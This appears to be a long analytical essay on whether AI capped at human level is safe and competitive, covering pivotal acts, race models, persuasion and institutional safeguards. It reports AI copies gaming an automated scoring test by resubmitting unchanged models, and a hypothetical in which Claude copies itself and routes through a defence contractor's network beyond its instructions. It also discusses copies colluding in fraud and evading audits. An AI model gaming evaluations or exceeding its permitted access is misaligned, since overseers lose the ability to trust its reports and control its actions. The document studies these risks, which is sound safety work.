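A capped workforce could bring an uncapped successor closer without trying to build one. Suppose its managers ask only for copies that need less computing power, and over five years the workforce makes five successive doublings in the efficiency of training and running its own model. The company could then run 32 times as many copies on the same chips, or use the same methods to train a much larger model, as though it had 32 times as much computing power. A rival that obtained the methods could also train a larger model, and it would have no reason to keep the cap.

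Limiting each AI worker to human-level ability doesn't limit what many of them can build together, unless the developer also restricts which projects they may work on and who may use the results.

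## Which strategic aims could human-bounded AI achieve?

The owner of a large AI workforce capped at human level could use it for work other than AI research. It could increase the owner's economic or military power, strengthen defences against cyberattacks and epidemics, advance safety research before uncapped systems arrive, or find and stop dangerous AI projects. How much the cap would matter depends on why people haven't already achieved these aims.

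The history of smallpox includes three kinds of obstacle. Doctors lacked an insight until Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796. After that they knew what to do, but for most of the next two centuries too few people were vaccinating in the places where the disease survived. The World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967, and the last natural case came ten years later. Some questions also took time to answer, because nobody could learn whether a vaccine still worked after ten years without waiting ten years.

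Human-bounded AI systems can do a lot of competent work, and they can shorten any delay caused by the time it takes to think. They might also have insights that no human has had yet, as Jenner did with vaccination. The only insights they can't have are those that no human could ever have, and people disagree about whether any exist.

### What more intelligence can't supply

Economists ask how much an extra worker or machine adds when other things are in short supply. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), proposed asking the same about intelligence. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he compares it to an air force, which gains little from hiring more pilots once it has run out of planes. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, lists his five limits:

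- Experiments take time. Cells divide at their own pace.
- Some problems need data that nobody has collected.
- Some systems, such as the weather, are too complex to predict far ahead.
- People may refuse to cooperate, or the law may require their consent.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Amodei was writing about "powerful AI", which he defines as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, rather than about capped systems. The limits he describes would hold a capped system back at least as much, but they would also reduce the advantage of being uncapped, because a more capable system would have to wait just as long for a trial. However, he expects intelligence to overcome most of these limits eventually.

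### Economic and military weight

In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, researcher Matthew Barnett argued that most of AI's economic effect will come from ordinary work, such as extracting resources, organising people and doing routine maintenance. He thought the popular image of "a country of geniuses in a data centre" was misleading, because only a small part of the economy pays for things like biological research. Ege Erdil, his colleague at the time, added that mathematics is just one input to technological progress, which probably has hundreds of bottlenecks.

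If they are right, an owner is short of competent work and would lose little if AI were capped at the level of a good professional. Even so, Barnett was only 70 to 80 percent sure that cheap AI as good as people at everything would push economic growth above 30 percent a year.

Strategic weight depends on an owner's share of the world economy, and that share takes time to grow. Suppose a country that produces 5 percent of the world's output grows by 30 percent a year thanks to capped workers, while everyone else grows by 3 percent. Its share would reach 14 percent after five years and 35 percent after ten, so it would need about a decade without being copied to gain a large share.

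Armies could put many copies of a human-bounded AI to work translating intercepted messages, planning supplies and operating drones. But they would still need equipment, just as the extra pilots in Amodei's example need planes. A million extra analysts would not give a general more artillery shells, and new factories take years to build. Hacking is the main exception, because the attacker needs little beyond computers.

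### Cyber and biological defence

Defending software takes a lot of work that professionals already know how to do. At the price per line that Sumner estimated for translating Bun, translating 40 million lines, roughly the size of the Linux kernel, into a language that prevents many memory errors would cost about $12 million. The kernel is much harder to translate and test than Bun, but a government could afford the job even at a hundred times that price.

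Software patches protect only the computers they are installed on. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted hospitals and companies around the world through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Attackers can run capped AI systems too, so defenders need a head start, and they need to persuade the owners of old machines to install patches in that time.

Waiting matters much more in biology. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine 11 months later. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days. Capped workers could have planned the trials and the production line too, but would still have had to wait for volunteers to encounter the virus.

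Human-bounded AI may be better suited to preventing an attack. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, describes an AI that emails DNA sequences to a company, which mails back the proteins for an unsuspecting person to mix. Companies could check every such order if they had enough copies of an AI that knew as much as a competent biologist. The copies would probably catch sequences that resemble known dangers, but a completely new design might get past them, as it might get past human biologists.

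### Safety research

Conjecture's plan for ending the acute risk period depended mostly on safety research. It wanted bounded systems to speed up work on epistemology (how people come to know things) and on formal alignment methods that would apply to a superintelligence. It also thought people could still learn a massive amount from existing systems. On this view, the field mainly lacks competent work.

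Yudkowsky partly agrees, writing in *AGI Ruin* that he doesn't think any of the difficulties he lists would be impossible for "merely human science and engineering" to solve, given a hundred years and unlimited retries. Human-bounded AIs that thought 10,000 times as fast as people would do a hundred years of thinking in under four days. But they could not provide the retries if, as Yudkowsky expects, the first serious failure with a sufficiently dangerous system kills everyone.

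*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment that tested how much large amounts of work can achieve. It covered ten failures, including deception, agreeing with users' mistakes and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. Each copy read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five tests, and the copy posted the result to a shared forum before trying again.

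A monitor rejected any method that used test data or imitated a stronger model's answers, and the scoring program disqualified any that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method improved the model's results on a test the copies had never seen. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The copies beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the copies, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The copies' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck.

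The copies seem to have succeeded through persistence more than originality. When they worked on the tendency to agree with users' mistakes, 98 percent of their methods were versions of one published technique. Runs that began with a human researcher's idea did no better than the others. In single trials, removing the shared forum cut the gain from 23 to 17 percent of what was possible, and removing the survey cut it from 29 to 21 percent. A capped system could do this kind of work cheaply, at about $4 an hour per copy.

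Chen and colleagues also had a model train a slightly more capable one, as a capped workforce would have to do to prepare for an uncapped successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours training an early version of Opus 4.8 and raised its score in simulated audits to 65 percent. The version Anthropic released scored 72 percent. However, the gap in ability between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 was tiny compared with the gap between a person and a superintelligence.

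The method works only if a test can score the result, and no test exists for failures that nobody has noticed. Failures that appear only after days of work would also require much slower experiments. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the gains persist after extensive further training. Their monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, a copy resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance.

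In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that some of the most important safety work has no reliable test. They point out that somebody has to judge whether all the evidence together shows that the next system is safe. Nobody can check that judgement by releasing the system and waiting to see what happens. The researchers think the judgement could be catastrophically wrong even if no AI were trying to sabotage the research.

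Suppose ten experiments each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system. If the experiments are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all rely on one assumption that has a 5 percent chance of being false, that chance could be as high as 5 percent, and adding more experiments that rely on the same assumption wouldn't lower it.

A cap would help with some of this. Bowkis and colleagues worry that AI systems doing research will make alien mistakes that reviewers don't recognise, and will rely on arguments that people can't follow. A system that reasoned as people do should have neither problem. But copies of such a system would still share blind spots and write more than anyone could read. If their developers trained them to win human approval, the remaining errors would be the ones people tend to miss.

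### An AI police force

In an online discussion of CoEm, one commenter suggested using capped systems as a digital police force to detect and stop rogue AGI. This might give people decades to solve alignment instead of a few years.

Detecting dangerous AI projects mostly takes a lot of work. Large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so human-bounded AI inspectors could compare chip sales, power use, satellite pictures and job advertisements worldwide. They would have to find a project early, since they might be no match for a superintelligence that was already running. Detection would also get harder as better software made smaller projects dangerous.

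Stopping a project takes authority, which extra work, time or insight can't replace. The International Atomic Energy Agency can monitor nuclear material around the world with a few hundred inspectors only because governments have agreed to let them in. If governments made a similar agreement about AI, human inspectors could start immediately, and capped systems would make the inspections cheaper and more thorough. Without such an agreement, the police force would have to break into other countries' data centres, which would be closer to war than to policing.

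### Yudkowsky's case against weak decisive acts

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that no use of AI is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. He calls an act that would stop them "pivotal". His example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that run most AI. He doesn't recommend this, and offers it only as a slight overestimate of the power required. His argument has six steps:

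1. Two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to. If the most powerful developers hold back, they only delay this, unless progress in chips and software stops everywhere.
2. Building a safe system does not stop the others. A sponge is safe too, but it won't prevent a rival from destroying the world six months later.
3. Somebody therefore has to use an AI for one very large act that does stop them.
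4. If people could do this unaided, they could do it today. Since they can't, the AI has to work out something that they could not.
5. People can't foresee all the effects of a plan that depends on facts they don't know, so checking the plan first won't make it safe.
6. The AI can't practise either, because nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at burning the world's GPUs. What it learns in safe training has to work the first time in dangerous conditions.

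Yudkowsky concludes that "there are no pivotal weak acts". Any AI that could perform a pivotal act would, like a nuclear reactor core, be safe only as long as its design kept it safe.

The fourth step doesn't rule out capped systems. People may be unable to do something today because there are too few of them or because it takes too long. The United States could not land anyone on the Moon in 1961 but did so in 1969, with a workforce that had only human abilities and peaked at about 400,000 people.

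Yudkowsky answers that the other developers don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as whoever is trying to stop them, whereas nobody was defending the Moon. A capped workforce might overpower such rivals if it were large and fast enough, but then weakness would no longer keep it safe. His argument therefore leaves open whether human-bounded AI could perform a decisive act, but it gives a strong reason to doubt that the cap alone would make the act safe.

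### Why he thinks better of uploads

Conjecture notes that Yudkowsky regards uploads (Hanson's "ems") as a comparatively safe approach. An upload is about as human-bounded as an AI could be. In one version, an AI uploads fifty researchers and runs them at 10,000 times human speed, so they do 500,000 years of work in a year.

This is consistent with his argument, because those fifty researchers would not be weak. If they were safe, it would be because they were trustworthy people and the emulation was faithful. An upload is a black box, so people would be trusting it because of how it was made. Conjecture says a CoEm would instead be safe because people could understand the system itself. Yudkowsky's approval of uploads therefore gives CoEm little support.

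He is also sceptical of building a humanlike mind from what people write. He argues that words record only the surface of human thought, and that a system powerful enough to reconstruct the rest would no longer really be imitating a human. Uploads avoid this problem, but critics suspect that anyone able to scan and run a brain would already have AI more capable than people.

### Replies

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, rejected the third step in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks AI can reduce the danger through many contributions, none of them decisive. It could advance alignment research, demonstrate the risks convincingly, and use resources that a hostile AI might otherwise use to grow. Capped systems could do all three.

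He also thinks the fifth step is probably wrong, because in almost every field of research, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it. That is true of mathematical proofs and bug fixes, but much less clear for the overall safety judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

Christiano would rather rely on governments than on a single company's act. He argues that a company powerful enough to shut down its rivals could also dictate to the rest of the world, and that governments would see it as a threat to their existence. He admits that countries have often failed to cooperate in this way even when the stakes were obvious. He still gives successful policy a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives human survival.

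*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* accepts Yudkowsky's claim that there are no weak pivotal acts, but argues that no single institution has to perform a pivotal act, because many institutions could together achieve the same result. It argues that aiming for this would create less dangerous relations between AI companies and armed forces than one company's secret plan would, though it concedes that the coordination would be very difficult.

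Christiano gave roughly even odds that AI trained to imitate human thought would be economically competitive by the time AI transforms the world. He also predicted that once AI could double the pace of AI research, it could greatly speed up alignment research. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was close to that doubling, at least on well-defined tasks. Chen and colleagues' experiment fits his prediction for failures that a test can measure, but it did not cover judgements that no test can score.

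## Would uncapped rivals outcompete human-bounded AI?

A capped system that would have transformed the economy of 2020 could be nearly worthless once uncapped systems are on sale, because customers, armies and laboratories could use those instead. Capped systems have an advantage over people because their owners can copy them, speed them up and run them around the clock. Owners of uncapped systems can do the same, so these abilities don't by themselves give capped systems an advantage over their rivals.

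Daniel Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) distinguishes three ways an AI system can be competitive. It is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as the best alternative, cost-competitive if it costs little more to build and run, and date-competitive if it is ready not much later. Kokotajlo counts speed, collective and quality intelligence all towards performance, so a system capped at human-level quality could still improve its performance through speed or collective intelligence.

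Which kind matters most depends on the contest. Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 project, sketched three scenarios as illustrations, without claiming they were the most likely.

| Scenario | What happens | What mostly decides the winner |
|---|---|---|
| FOOM | One project's AI improves so fast that the project gains decisive power | Date |
| Gradual economic takeover | Billions of AI agents come to dominate the economy over several decades | Cost and performance |
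| Final conflict | Powerful factions compete for almost a decade through propaganda, alliances and strategy | Performance |

He also rated a relative of cognitive emulation called iterated distillation and amplification, in which developers train an AI to imitate people and then scale it up. He thought it fairly date-competitive but weaker on cost and performance. In the FOOM scenario, he didn't expect its weaker performance to matter, because it would still be good enough to start the runaway improvement. A developer who enforces a cap can't rely on this, because the cap prevents that improvement.

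### When numbers can replace quality

Suppose an uncapped system answers fifty customer letters an hour and a capped one answers ten equally good ones. The letters can be divided among copies, so five capped copies do the work of one uncapped system. A buyer will choose the capped copies if each costs less than a fifth as much to run.

Making more attempts helps much less when only the best one counts, as when several companies compete to design the best battery. Suppose the quality of a capped system's designs follows a bell curve. The best of 1,000 designs averages about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. If a rival's typical design is 6 standard deviations above that mean, its first attempt will usually beat the best of the million.

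The table shows how many attempts the capped system needs for an even chance of matching one typical attempt by the rival.

| Rival's lead, in standard deviations | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 500 |
| 4 | 22,000 |
| 5 | 2.4 million |
| 6 | 700 million |

It is therefore easy to overcome a small lead but almost impossible to overcome a large one. The rival can also try more than once. If it made 1,000 attempts with the same spread, its best would average about 9.2, and the capped system would need more than 10¹⁹ attempts to match that.

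Like repeated sampling, the method is practical only where an automatic test can pick out the best attempt. Checking 700 million designs at one minute each would take a person nearly 6,000 years of full-time work.

Falling costs let the capped system's developer run more copies, but the best attempt improves only slowly as copies are added. If the developer can afford 170 times as many copies after two years, as Epoch AI's price trend implies, the best attempt rises from 3.2 to about 4.5 standard deviations above the system's typical attempt. The capped system still falls further behind if the rival's typical attempt improves by more than 1.3 standard deviations over the same period.

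These figures are only an illustration, because nobody has measured such a gap for batteries or most other work, and the bell curve is an assumption. If quality were distributed as unequally as papers per scientist in Lotka's counts, the best of a million attempts would typically be about a thousand times as good as the best of a thousand. Making more attempts would then help far more, but it would also help the rival more.

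AI under a hard cap would do worse than the table suggests. The table assumes a bell curve, which has no upper end, so enough attempts would eventually produce a design that matches any rival. If a cap stopped every design at 4 standard deviations above the mean, even a billion attempts would not produce a better one.

### Where a cap already costs something

In some fields uncapped systems have overtaken strong human experts, so a developer who caps a system today gives up performance in those fields. In July 2025, when Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best AI system solved about 5 percent of them. In September 2026, the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version of the set.

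A cap at the level of one named mathematician would probably rule out that score, because the problems span many branches of mathematics and each needs a specialist. A cap at the combined ability of the best experts could still allow it, since mathematicians wrote the problems and knew the answers. How much the cap limits performance here depends almost entirely on which human reference it uses.

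Persuasion matters more for power. In June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford published a preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. The AI systems they tested were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. In Kokotajlo's final conflict, a faction limited to human-level persuaders would face an opponent with better ones.

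A cap's effect on this advantage depends on where the advantage comes from. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a 2025 study that Hackenburg also led, found that chatbots persuade people largely by including many factual claims in their answers, and that the more persuasive chatbots tended to be less accurate. A fast system with human-level judgement and a good reference library could supply many of those claims. If the best systems instead find arguments that no human debater would think of, a cap would remove the advantage.

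Chess has the longest record of people working alongside superior machines. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and programs, beating grandmasters who also used programs. Human judgement still added something then, but engines have since become so strong that a player who overrules one usually chooses a worse move.

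The best chess engines are rated around 3,600, while Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human ever, peaked at 2,882. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but a 700-point gap would mean that the weaker player gets less than 2 percent of the points from their games.

Adding more human players doesn't close a gap like that. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played one game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players. The crowd played far better than most of its members could have alone, and Kasparov found the game extremely hard work, but he won in 62 moves.

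### Work that has a ceiling

In other work, a more capable system has little room to do better. If a capped system gets every payslip right in a payroll for 500 employees, an uncapped one can only match it. The need for physical access also limits both systems equally, since neither can inspect a lift cable until somebody opens the shaft.

On long jobs, a capped system could outperform a smarter one if it makes fewer mistakes. If a job has 100 steps and a system gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it finishes without a mistake only 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, that rises to 90 percent.

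But a cap doesn't provide this reliability and could prevent it. In *Cognitive Emulation*, Conjecture hoped that a bounded system would, when in doubt, fail in the ways people fail. That makes its mistakes easier to anticipate, but people make plenty of mistakes in payrolls. A customer who wants fewer errors than a careful clerk makes will prefer a system that can outperform the clerk. A developer could avoid this problem by capping the difficulty of the tasks but not the accuracy, although a system that never makes mistakes is already unlike any human.

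### The cost of keeping a person involved

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that an AI restricted to giving advice will lose to one that acts. The economic reason is that an agent doesn't have to wait for a person to carry out its suggestions. Gwern adds that agents will be more intelligent because they can take actions that improve their own thinking, such as deciding what data to acquire and when to use a memory, a program or the internet.

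For example, a tax-advice tool answers from the information it already has. An agent can detect uncertainty about a rule, find the relevant court judgment, test its answer on last year's accounts and keep a note for the next client. On this argument, people who rely on tools face competitors whose AI can do more and is more intelligent, so they have a strong incentive to switch to agents.

Companies already have an incentive to make AI more agentic. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says AI labs are doing so because users want it and it makes business sense.

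Gwern's argument applies directly to cognitive emulation (CoEm). In the Clearer Thinking interview, Leahy insisted that a CoEm is not an agent. It would supply the reasoning, and its user would supply the goals and the will to act on them. But the argument is much weaker against AI that is capped at human level and allowed to act as an agent. RAND, an American research organisation, models the economic effects of a similar choice between Tool World, where AI only assists people, and Agent World, where AI can replicate itself and do tasks alone at least as well as people. A capped system that equalled people and worked alone could belong in Agent World.

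Human supervision becomes a larger share of an AI system's cost as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a person who earns $60 an hour spends one minute checking each hour of an AI copy's work, at a cost of $1. The copies in Chen and colleagues' safety experiment cost about $4 an hour, so checking would add about 25 percent. If computing became ten times cheaper, a copy would cost about 40 cents an hour, but checking its work would still cost $1. An unsupervised rival with the same computing costs could then undercut the supervised system by more than two-thirds.

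Making a system understandable also costs money. Leahy and Alfour proposed "Empty Language Models", which would first learn patterns of reasoning without facts. Developers would then add facts one at a time and check what the model concluded from each. Leahy and Alfour said a true version was too expensive for Conjecture to build, so the company worked on adjusting existing models.

How much more a capped system can cost and still compete depends on the contest. One participant in the Alignment Forum discussion of *Three kinds of competitiveness* suggested that in the final conflict, doubling a system's intelligence would be worth as much as cutting its price to 1 percent of the original. "Twice as intelligent" has no agreed meaning, but the comparison shows why a single figure for affordable overhead is misleading. A 30 percent surcharge might drive away a payroll software developer's customers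 but would hardly matter to a government choosing a strategic adviser.

### Racing to finish first

Kokotajlo gives the example of two projects in the FOOM scenario. One is building a system twice as capable as the other's at half the price, but it loses because its system will take 100 days longer. A capped system could in principle win such a race by arriving first, but only if its owner could use it to stop or outpace the better system due 100 days later.

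In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then all at Oxford, modelled what a race does to safety in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of

*c* − *s*

builds the first powerful AI, and the race is over. With probability *s* that AI is safe. Otherwise there is a disaster and nobody gains anything. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them.

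Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. That would be worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is the better choice whenever *s* is greater than

Δ/*e*

so the leader can't afford a higher safety level than this. With complete enmity (*e* = 1), it can spend its lead on safety and nothing more. A lead of 0.2 then buys a 20 percent chance that the AI is safe. If *e* is 0.5, the same lead buys 40 percent.

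The main result is that extra teams and extra enmity can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. With complete enmity and μ at 1, the average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five, so the chance of disaster rises from 67 to 83 percent. Information also increases the danger. If two such teams knew no capabilities, not even their own, each would choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster would be 50 percent instead of 67.

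A cap works like safety precautions in this model, because it sacrifices performance to reduce risk. A leader can still win with a cap that lowers its performance by less than Δ/*e*, but a developer who starts behind can't win with any cap. But the model's assumptions are harsh. Every gain in safety reduces competitiveness by an equal amount, second place is worth nothing unless the winner is safe, and the teams can't make agreements. A capped system that earned money during the race, or that customers preferred, would violate the first assumption.

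### Could cognitive emulation have kept up?

Several commenters on Conjecture's proposal thought a CoEm would take too long to build. One considered it harder to build than any other AGI because it resembled the AI that people had tried to build before deep learning. Those attempts achieved little until researchers accepted methods they didn't understand.

The same reader thought there was only a small gap between an AI capable enough to help solve alignment and a very dangerous one. In their view, an opaque system would probably be the first to become that helpful, and its successors would become dangerous before CoEm could catch up. This criticism is serious because a CoEm could be as good at alignment research as Conjecture hoped and still arrive too late.

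Another commenter thought Conjecture should have started seven years earlier, and that finishing in time would now take "huge miracles". Someone replied that in the race to sequence the human genome, a competitor with a different method joined about seven years late, and both projects finished at about the same time. But the latecomer, Celera Genomics, chose its method because it was faster and also used data that the public project had released, whereas Conjecture expected its own method to be slower.

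A third reader asked what it would have taken for Microsoft to release a CoEm instead of Sydney, the erratic chatbot it added to Bing in February 2023. The reader suggested interviewing the people who made that decision, because better research alone wouldn't have changed it. Microsoft wanted to challenge Google quickly, and a safer product ready years later wouldn't have done that.

Leahy's security requirements would have been another handicap. He told Clearer Thinking that a CoEm would need the kind of protection a nation state can provide, in case somebody stole it and removed the safety measures. He also said its developers should stop publishing their research. A company that can't let customers or outside researchers examine its system will find it harder to win their trust.

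Conjecture's decision to end the project in 2026 fits these predictions but is weak evidence for them, because Conjecture was a small company and a much larger effort might have gone further.

### What buyers might want from a capped system

Leahy and Alfour argued that people build better products when they understand how those products work. They retold a former Oracle employee's account of the company's database program, which had millions of lines of code that nobody fully understood. After changing one line, programmers had to run millions of tests, which took days, and then fix thousands of failures. Leahy and Alfour think AI developers are worse off, because they can't test the parts of a neural network separately.

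Their alternative is to increase the number of tasks a system can do without making its underlying model more powerful. One inspiration was Voyager, a research project in which GPT-4 played Minecraft by writing small programs for tasks such as making a chest. Later programs could reuse earlier ones, so the system learned more while a person could still read everything it had learned. Voyager also produced clumsy duplicates, such as a second version of a program for mining exactly five pieces of coal. Keeping a growing library of programs tidy remained an unsolved problem.

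A capped system could appeal to buyers who have to explain their decisions. A bank that refuses a loan may need to tell the customer and the regulator why. If a capped system can show the rule it applied, the bank might reasonably choose it over a system that predicts defaults slightly better but whose decisions can't be explained.

The history that Leahy and Alfour cite supports them only partly. They praise the relational model, a way of organising databases first proposed in 1969, which still dominates because it is both clear and fast. But they also argue that AI differs from ordinary software, which programmers eventually can't extend if they don't understand it. AI developers can keep adding ability with more data and computing power, even without understanding how the system works. If that is right, developers of legible AI can't count on opaque rivals getting stuck, as the designers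 of a good database could.

Most buyers don't need superhuman ability. If a capped system books a dentist's appointments correctly, the dentist gains nothing by paying for one that can also do research mathematics. Developers already sell smaller, cheaper models alongside their best ones for such work. If most of AI's economic effect comes from ordinary jobs, as Barnett expects, capped systems could earn a lot of money even when uncapped rivals exist.

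Capped systems are safest from competition in work where greater capability makes no difference, but such work rarely brings strategic power. Checking DNA orders and installing security patches are exceptions, although the opponent in either case may be an uncapped system looking for a flaw that the capped one can't find.

### How long a lead lasts

A developer could also reach human level before its rivals, stop there and use the lead. If it is twelve months ahead, rivals will catch up in twelve months at their present pace, or in six if AI has doubled that pace. The developer can keep improving efficiency during that time, but it can't extend its lead in ability without breaking the cap.

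A lead of six or twelve months is long enough for many short safety experiments, but not for a five-year drug trial. It improves safety only if rivals adopt the results, and they may not if the methods slow them down.

Over longer periods, small disadvantages add up. Suppose companies using uncapped AI grow by 40 percent a year and those using capped AI grow by 30 percent. If they start at the same size, the uncapped companies will be about twice as large after ten years and nine times as large after thirty. Kokotajlo applies this reasoning to any safety measure that puts its users at a disadvantage, because at least one competitor will probably be willing to do without it. He adds that the gain from doing without it may be small, and would then matter only when competition on cost and performance is extremely intense.

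He suggested hoping for a race of moderate length. If the race is too short, nobody has time to make AI safe, and if it lasts for decades, competitors have time to abandon everything that makes their systems slightly slower or more expensive. A capped system has its best chance in between, provided its developer starts with a lead, which Conjecture never had.

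## Do speed and scale defeat the safety case for a human-level cap?

An owner could try to keep up with uncapped rivals by running a capped system faster and in more copies, but that might undo the reason for capping it. As Conjecture and Leahy made it, the case that a human-level cap is safe has four premises:

1. People cannot invent the most dangerous technologies, so a system with human abilities cannot either.
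2. The system fails in ways that people recognise, because it thinks as they do.
3. Laws and institutions already cope with minds of this ability.
4. People can follow the system's reasoning and check it.

If all four are true, a capped system is about as dangerous as a person in the same job, and societies know how to live with that level of danger.

Conjecture's replacement test expresses the same idea. If CoEms replace the people in any scheme, it should work much as before. In a footnote, Conjecture calls the test a good way to tell a CoEm from "just slightly fancier unaligned AGI".

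Suppose a bank replaces the twenty people who approve its large payments with twenty copies of a capped AI that work at human speed. The bank might notice little difference, and the system would pass the test. But apart from lower costs, the bank would gain little that it couldn't get by hiring twenty people. It would gain far more by running 1,000 copies at ten times human speed, but the test gives no clear result for that case because it replaces one person with one system. Adding 1,000 people who worked around the clock would drastically change a payments department, even though they were all human.

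### What a thousand people can invent

John von Neumann did important calculations for the plutonium bomb, but he could not have built an atomic bomb alone. The Manhattan Project needed about 130,000 workers to build it. Leahy's own account suggests that this is normal in science. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he said that a massive amount of human thinking happens outside the brain, in tools, social networks and institutions. If so, a limit on what one mind can invent is a poor guide to what 1,000 such minds could invent together.

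The cap would still exclude any technology that no number of people could ever invent. Defenders could therefore concentrate on kinds of danger that experts already understand, such as engineered viruses and malicious software. Merging what the copies learn, or having them build an uncapped successor, could weaken this protection.

Human inventions can also arrive too quickly for anyone to prepare. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and the first atomic bomb exploded six and a half years later. Physicists who thought ten times as fast would do the same thinking in eight months, though enriching the uranium would still take as long.

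### Familiar mistakes, made very quickly

Suppose a bank clerk misreads a new rule about payments abroad. She handles ten payments an hour and a colleague notices after half an hour, so the bank has to correct five payments. If 1,000 copies of an AI clerk misread the rule in the same way and work ten times as fast, the colleague could recognise the mistake just as easily, but after half an hour the bank would have to correct 50,000 payments.

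Copies also share their weak points, so a message that fools one will probably fool the others. A swindler who fools one human clerk has to start again with the next, who may be more suspicious. Users look for messages that fool the AI. Leahy recalled that OpenAI's engineers tried very hard to stop ChatGPT from saying bad things, and that people on Twitter defeated their efforts within two hours.

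One safety advantage of uniformity is that a bank can correct every copy at once. Retraining 1,000 clerks would take weeks, and some would forget what they were taught.

People know how human thinking fails only over the length of a human life, and the longest confirmed life lasted 122 years. Conjecture conceded that it didn't expect human thinking to stay sound through 100,000 years of recursive self-improvement. A copy of a human-level AI that runs day and night at ten times human speed does 87,600 hours of human work in a calendar year, more than a person does in a forty-year career. At 10,000 times human speed, it would do 100,000 years of thinking in a decade.

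Conjecture was describing a mind that keeps changing itself, which is riskier than one that only runs for a long time. An operator can prevent most of the change by keeping the weights fixed and starting every job with a fresh copy. But that discards whatever the previous copy learned, which makes the AI less useful as an employee.

Many copies can also drift as a group. In ten calendar years, 1,000 copies running at ten times human speed would accumulate 100,000 years of experience in total, though no copy would have more than 100. If each copy read notes left by earlier ones, their shared beliefs could still change completely. Human societies have abandoned whole religions and moral codes in far less time, even though none of their members lived much longer than a century.

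### Institutions for people who sleep, differ and fear prison

Banks often require two employees to approve a large payment. If one employee in 100 would help to steal, and the two employees' willingness to steal is independent, the chance that both would help is 1 in 10,000. Two copies of an AI with the same weights and instructions are more like one person signing twice. If training has a 1 in 100 chance of producing a system willing to steal, the chance that both copies are willing is also close to 1 in 100.

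American bank regulators also advise banks to send staff in sensitive jobs on leave for two consecutive weeks every year. Many frauds need daily attention to stay hidden, and a substitute may notice something odd. A bank could likewise switch off an AI copy for two weeks, but a substitute with the same weights might continue the fraud.

Some safeguards depend on people being slow, though nobody designed them that way. *A couple of questions about Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation* argues that societies developed largely by trial and error, and that their stability rests on human limits nobody has noticed. Its example is an authoritarian country where many people want to remove the ruler. A protest large enough to overwhelm the police usually has to start small, and the police can break it up before it grows. AI copies that coordinated much faster than people might make such governments less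 stable. That could be welcome, but the same speed could help someone overthrow a democracy.

Another Conjecture footnote says that legal systems take for granted people's emotional, cultural and self-preservational limits, as well as their limited abilities. Yet Conjecture also expected that developers could leave most emotions, values and desires out of a CoEm, and Leahy said it would have no emotions or personality. A clerk who is tempted to steal thinks about prison, her children and what her colleagues would say. A system without those concerns could have the same abilities as the clerk but lack most of what keeps her honest. It might also have no motive of its own to steal, in which case the main danger would be the person giving it instructions.

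Courts can punish that person only if they can identify them. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household in 2030 that lets Anthropic's Claude speed up its internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, which work with AI agents from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, the others say they stayed within their instructions, and nobody can tell which of them decided to use the contractor's network.

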